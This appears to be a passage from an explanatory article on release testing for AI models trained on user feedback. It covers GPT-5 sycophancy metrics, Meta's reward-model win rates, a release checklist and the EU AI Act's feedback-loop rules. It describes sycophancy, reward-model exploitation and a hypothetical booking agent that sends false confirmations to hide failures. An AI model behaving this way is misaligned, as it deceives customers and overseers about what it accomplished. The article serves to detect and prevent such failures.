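Users' reactions did help train at least one part of GPT-5, which came out the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which model answers each question. OpenAI trains the router on how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

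For GPT-5, OpenAI also scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI then examined a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

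OpenAI's A/B test in April counted only users' reactions. A test that counted sycophantic replies could have revealed the sycophancy. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader scored the training conversations and the test replies. If the same grader scored both, the model may have partly learned to write replies that this grader scores well, so a different grader or human readers should confirm the improvement.

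OpenAI's published safety tests now also cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it was researching the problem but didn't check for it before release. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* presents new test sets that cover this reliance, and compares the August 2025 and October versions of the default model.

### Meta's twelfth version

At Meta, a live test exposed a bad update that the company's reward model had strongly favoured. The update was the twelfth version of the CharacterFlywheel models, from November 2024. Nie and colleagues had a reward model score the new and old versions' replies to the same messages. They then calculated the new version's win rate, the share of messages on which it scored higher, separately for messages from ordinary users and from internal testers.

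A seven-day A/B test then measured the breadth and depth of engagement with the AI characters. Breadth reflects how regularly people chatted, and depth reflects how much they chatted, among those who chatted at all.

| Version | Win rate, users' messages | Win rate, internal messages | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
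| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' messages but the worst result with actual users. The fall in depth was barely statistically significant (95% interval 0.2% to 5.6%), but a version that won 70.7% of comparisons should have done much better. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

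They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat 65% as the upper limit, and take a large difference between the two win rates as a warning. They write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and did well. But version 14 reached 68.1% on users' messages and was one of the most successful, and version 11 had also exceeded 65%. The difference between the win rates distinguishes the failed version more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, which failed, compared with 11 points for version 14 and 3 points for version 11. With only one failure, nobody can say exactly where either limit should be.

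### Engagement and benefit

Meta's A/B test worked because the company wanted more engagement and measured it directly, but the test doesn't show that the successful versions were good for people. Someone may chat for longer because a character is good company, or because they are lonely and the character flatters them, and a week of usage data can't show which. Nie and colleagues also track unnecessary refusals and failures to follow instructions, and run safety checks, but their main measures of success are breadth and depth of engagement.

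OpenAI has faced the same objection. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* that the company says it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI still relied on returning users as a key measure of success. Both can be true, because people may return often for short, useful conversations.

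For an agent that carries out tasks, engagement can rise when the agent does worse. A hotel customer who has to come back twice to fix a booking looks more engaged than one whose booking was right the first time. Engagement measures still have some merit, because people tend to return to products that help them, and a single flattering answer is more likely to earn a thumbs up than to create a habit.

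### A release checklist

The developer should set a limit for each check before seeing any results, because a bad number is easy to explain away when everyone wants to release the update.

1. Outcome checks: look up the result of every test session, including sessions in which a tool fails. Ratings can improve while results get worse.
2. Audited sessions: have people examine a fresh random sample from each version. Software may not check everything the customer asked for, and customers may misjudge a new version more often than the old one.
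3. Sycophancy tests: include customers who are wrong and customers who are right. Otherwise, an agent could pass by contradicting everyone.
4. Small groups: report results separately for customers with unusual needs, because an average can hide serious harm to a few people.
5. Delayed measures: ask again once customers know the outcome. Some failures are invisible when they first rate the agent.
6. Expert objections: let an experienced tester hold up a release until someone has investigated the concern. Testers can notice problems that no one has built a test for.
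7. Rollback: keep the previous version ready to run and practise restoring it. Some failures will get through every other check.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5 is a good example of how to test what an agent does when a tool fails. The company switched off tools or made them return error codes, then counted deceptive replies. In browsing tasks with broken tools, it found deception in 61% of replies from its older o3 model and 11% from GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 model on impossible tasks, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

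Small live tests can easily miss a decline. With 400 sessions for each version of the booking agent, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates would be about 5.7 percentage points. With 2,000 each, it would be 2.6 points, and the developer would usually detect a four-point decline. Showing that an update is safe takes more data than catching a bad one. If the developer will accept a loss of at most two points, the test needs about 6,300 sessions per version to have an 80% chance of clearing an update that is exactly as good as the old version. Checking that many sessions is practical when software can look up the reservations, but not when each check takes a phone call.

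Small groups need their own analysis. If 2% of customers need an accessible room, 2,000 sessions will include about 40 of them. If an update lowers their success rate from 80% to 50%, 12 more of their bookings will fail, but the overall rate will fall by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. However, a developer who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed (1 − 0.95^20, treating the groups as independent). A bad result for one group is therefore a reason to collect more of its sessions before deciding.

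Reviewers may also be too optimistic about updates. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent's moves in a simple game, and the software then offered a new policy that matched the corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse, but they still tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Participants were better at telling good updates from bad ones after watching the old and new policies play on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

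That method needs a reliable score to find the revealing cases. The game provided one, and the hotel's records can provide one for the booking agent. The developer can run the same requests through both versions in a test system, pick out the requests that only one version booked correctly, and show reviewers the two conversations for each request side by side.

Letting testers block a release can delay it unnecessarily, because some will object to harmless changes in tone. The developer can limit delays by asking testers to point to specific conversations and setting a deadline for investigating them. If a tester complains that the agent "sounds too certain", the developer can count how often it sounds certain and is wrong.

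Restoring the old version doesn't repair the harm already done. If an update has sent customers false booking confirmations, the developer still has to find those customers and fix their bookings. The developer also has to keep customers' ratings of the faulty version out of the training data, or the next version may learn the same behaviour. The developer can find these ratings by their version numbers in the feedback record.

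### The two booking versions

Suppose the developer runs these checks on the original booking agent and the version that hides its errors. The developer starts with the staged conversations because they involve no real customers, then randomly assigns 2,000 live sessions to each version. In this example, everyone answers the question on arrival.

| Check | Original | Hides its errors |
|---|---|---|
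| False confirmations in 100 staged sessions where the hotel's system rejects the booking | 2 | 97 |
| Customers' false claims corrected, of 100 staged | 91 | 90 |
| Correct reservations, of 2,000 live sessions | 1,600 | 1,520 |
| Correct reservations for accessible rooms, of 40 | 31 | 30 |
| Other unmet requests found in 100 audited sessions | 4 | 5 |
| "Yes, the hotel had the booking I asked for" | 80% | 76% |
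| Thumbs-up share among volunteers | 42.9% | 77.5% |

The staged rejections are enough to stop the release before the new version reaches a customer. A developer who skipped them would still see the success rate fall by four points in the live test (95% interval 1.4 to 6.6). The answers on arrival also count against the new version, but they may take weeks to come in. The thumbs-up share is the only measure that clearly favours the new version.

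The sycophancy test, the accessible rooms and the audit show almost no difference between the versions. Each is meant to detect a different kind of fault, so the staged rejections are still needed even if one of these gives a good result.

The live test would also have left 480 customers who used the new version without a correct booking, though many would have received a confirmation that looked normal. A developer who tests on real customers should check the confirmations against the hotel's records every day and contact anyone whose reservation is missing.

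### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act will require developers of some AI systems to control what those systems learn from their own use. The relevant part, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

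Software that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, though a hotel-booking agent normally would not. If recruiters rate only the applicants that a screening agent recommends, and it seldom recommends people who have taken a career break, it gets few ratings that could correct this mistake, and each new round of training may repeat it. The developer could reduce this risk by having recruiters also assess a random sample of the applicants the agent did not recommend.

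The article doesn't define what counts as continuing to learn. A system that retrains itself on users' reactions every few hours seems clearly covered. A developer who reads comments and edits a prompt by hand has a better argument that the rule doesn't apply.

The same article requires protection, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data. Malicious ratings could be one such attempt. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says monitoring after release should help developers address risks from systems that keep learning. Neither text prescribes particular tests, but outcome checks and audits of each new version would help a developer show how it controls these risks.

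The duty does not apply yet. An amending law from July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changed the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, developers and the authorities using them must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
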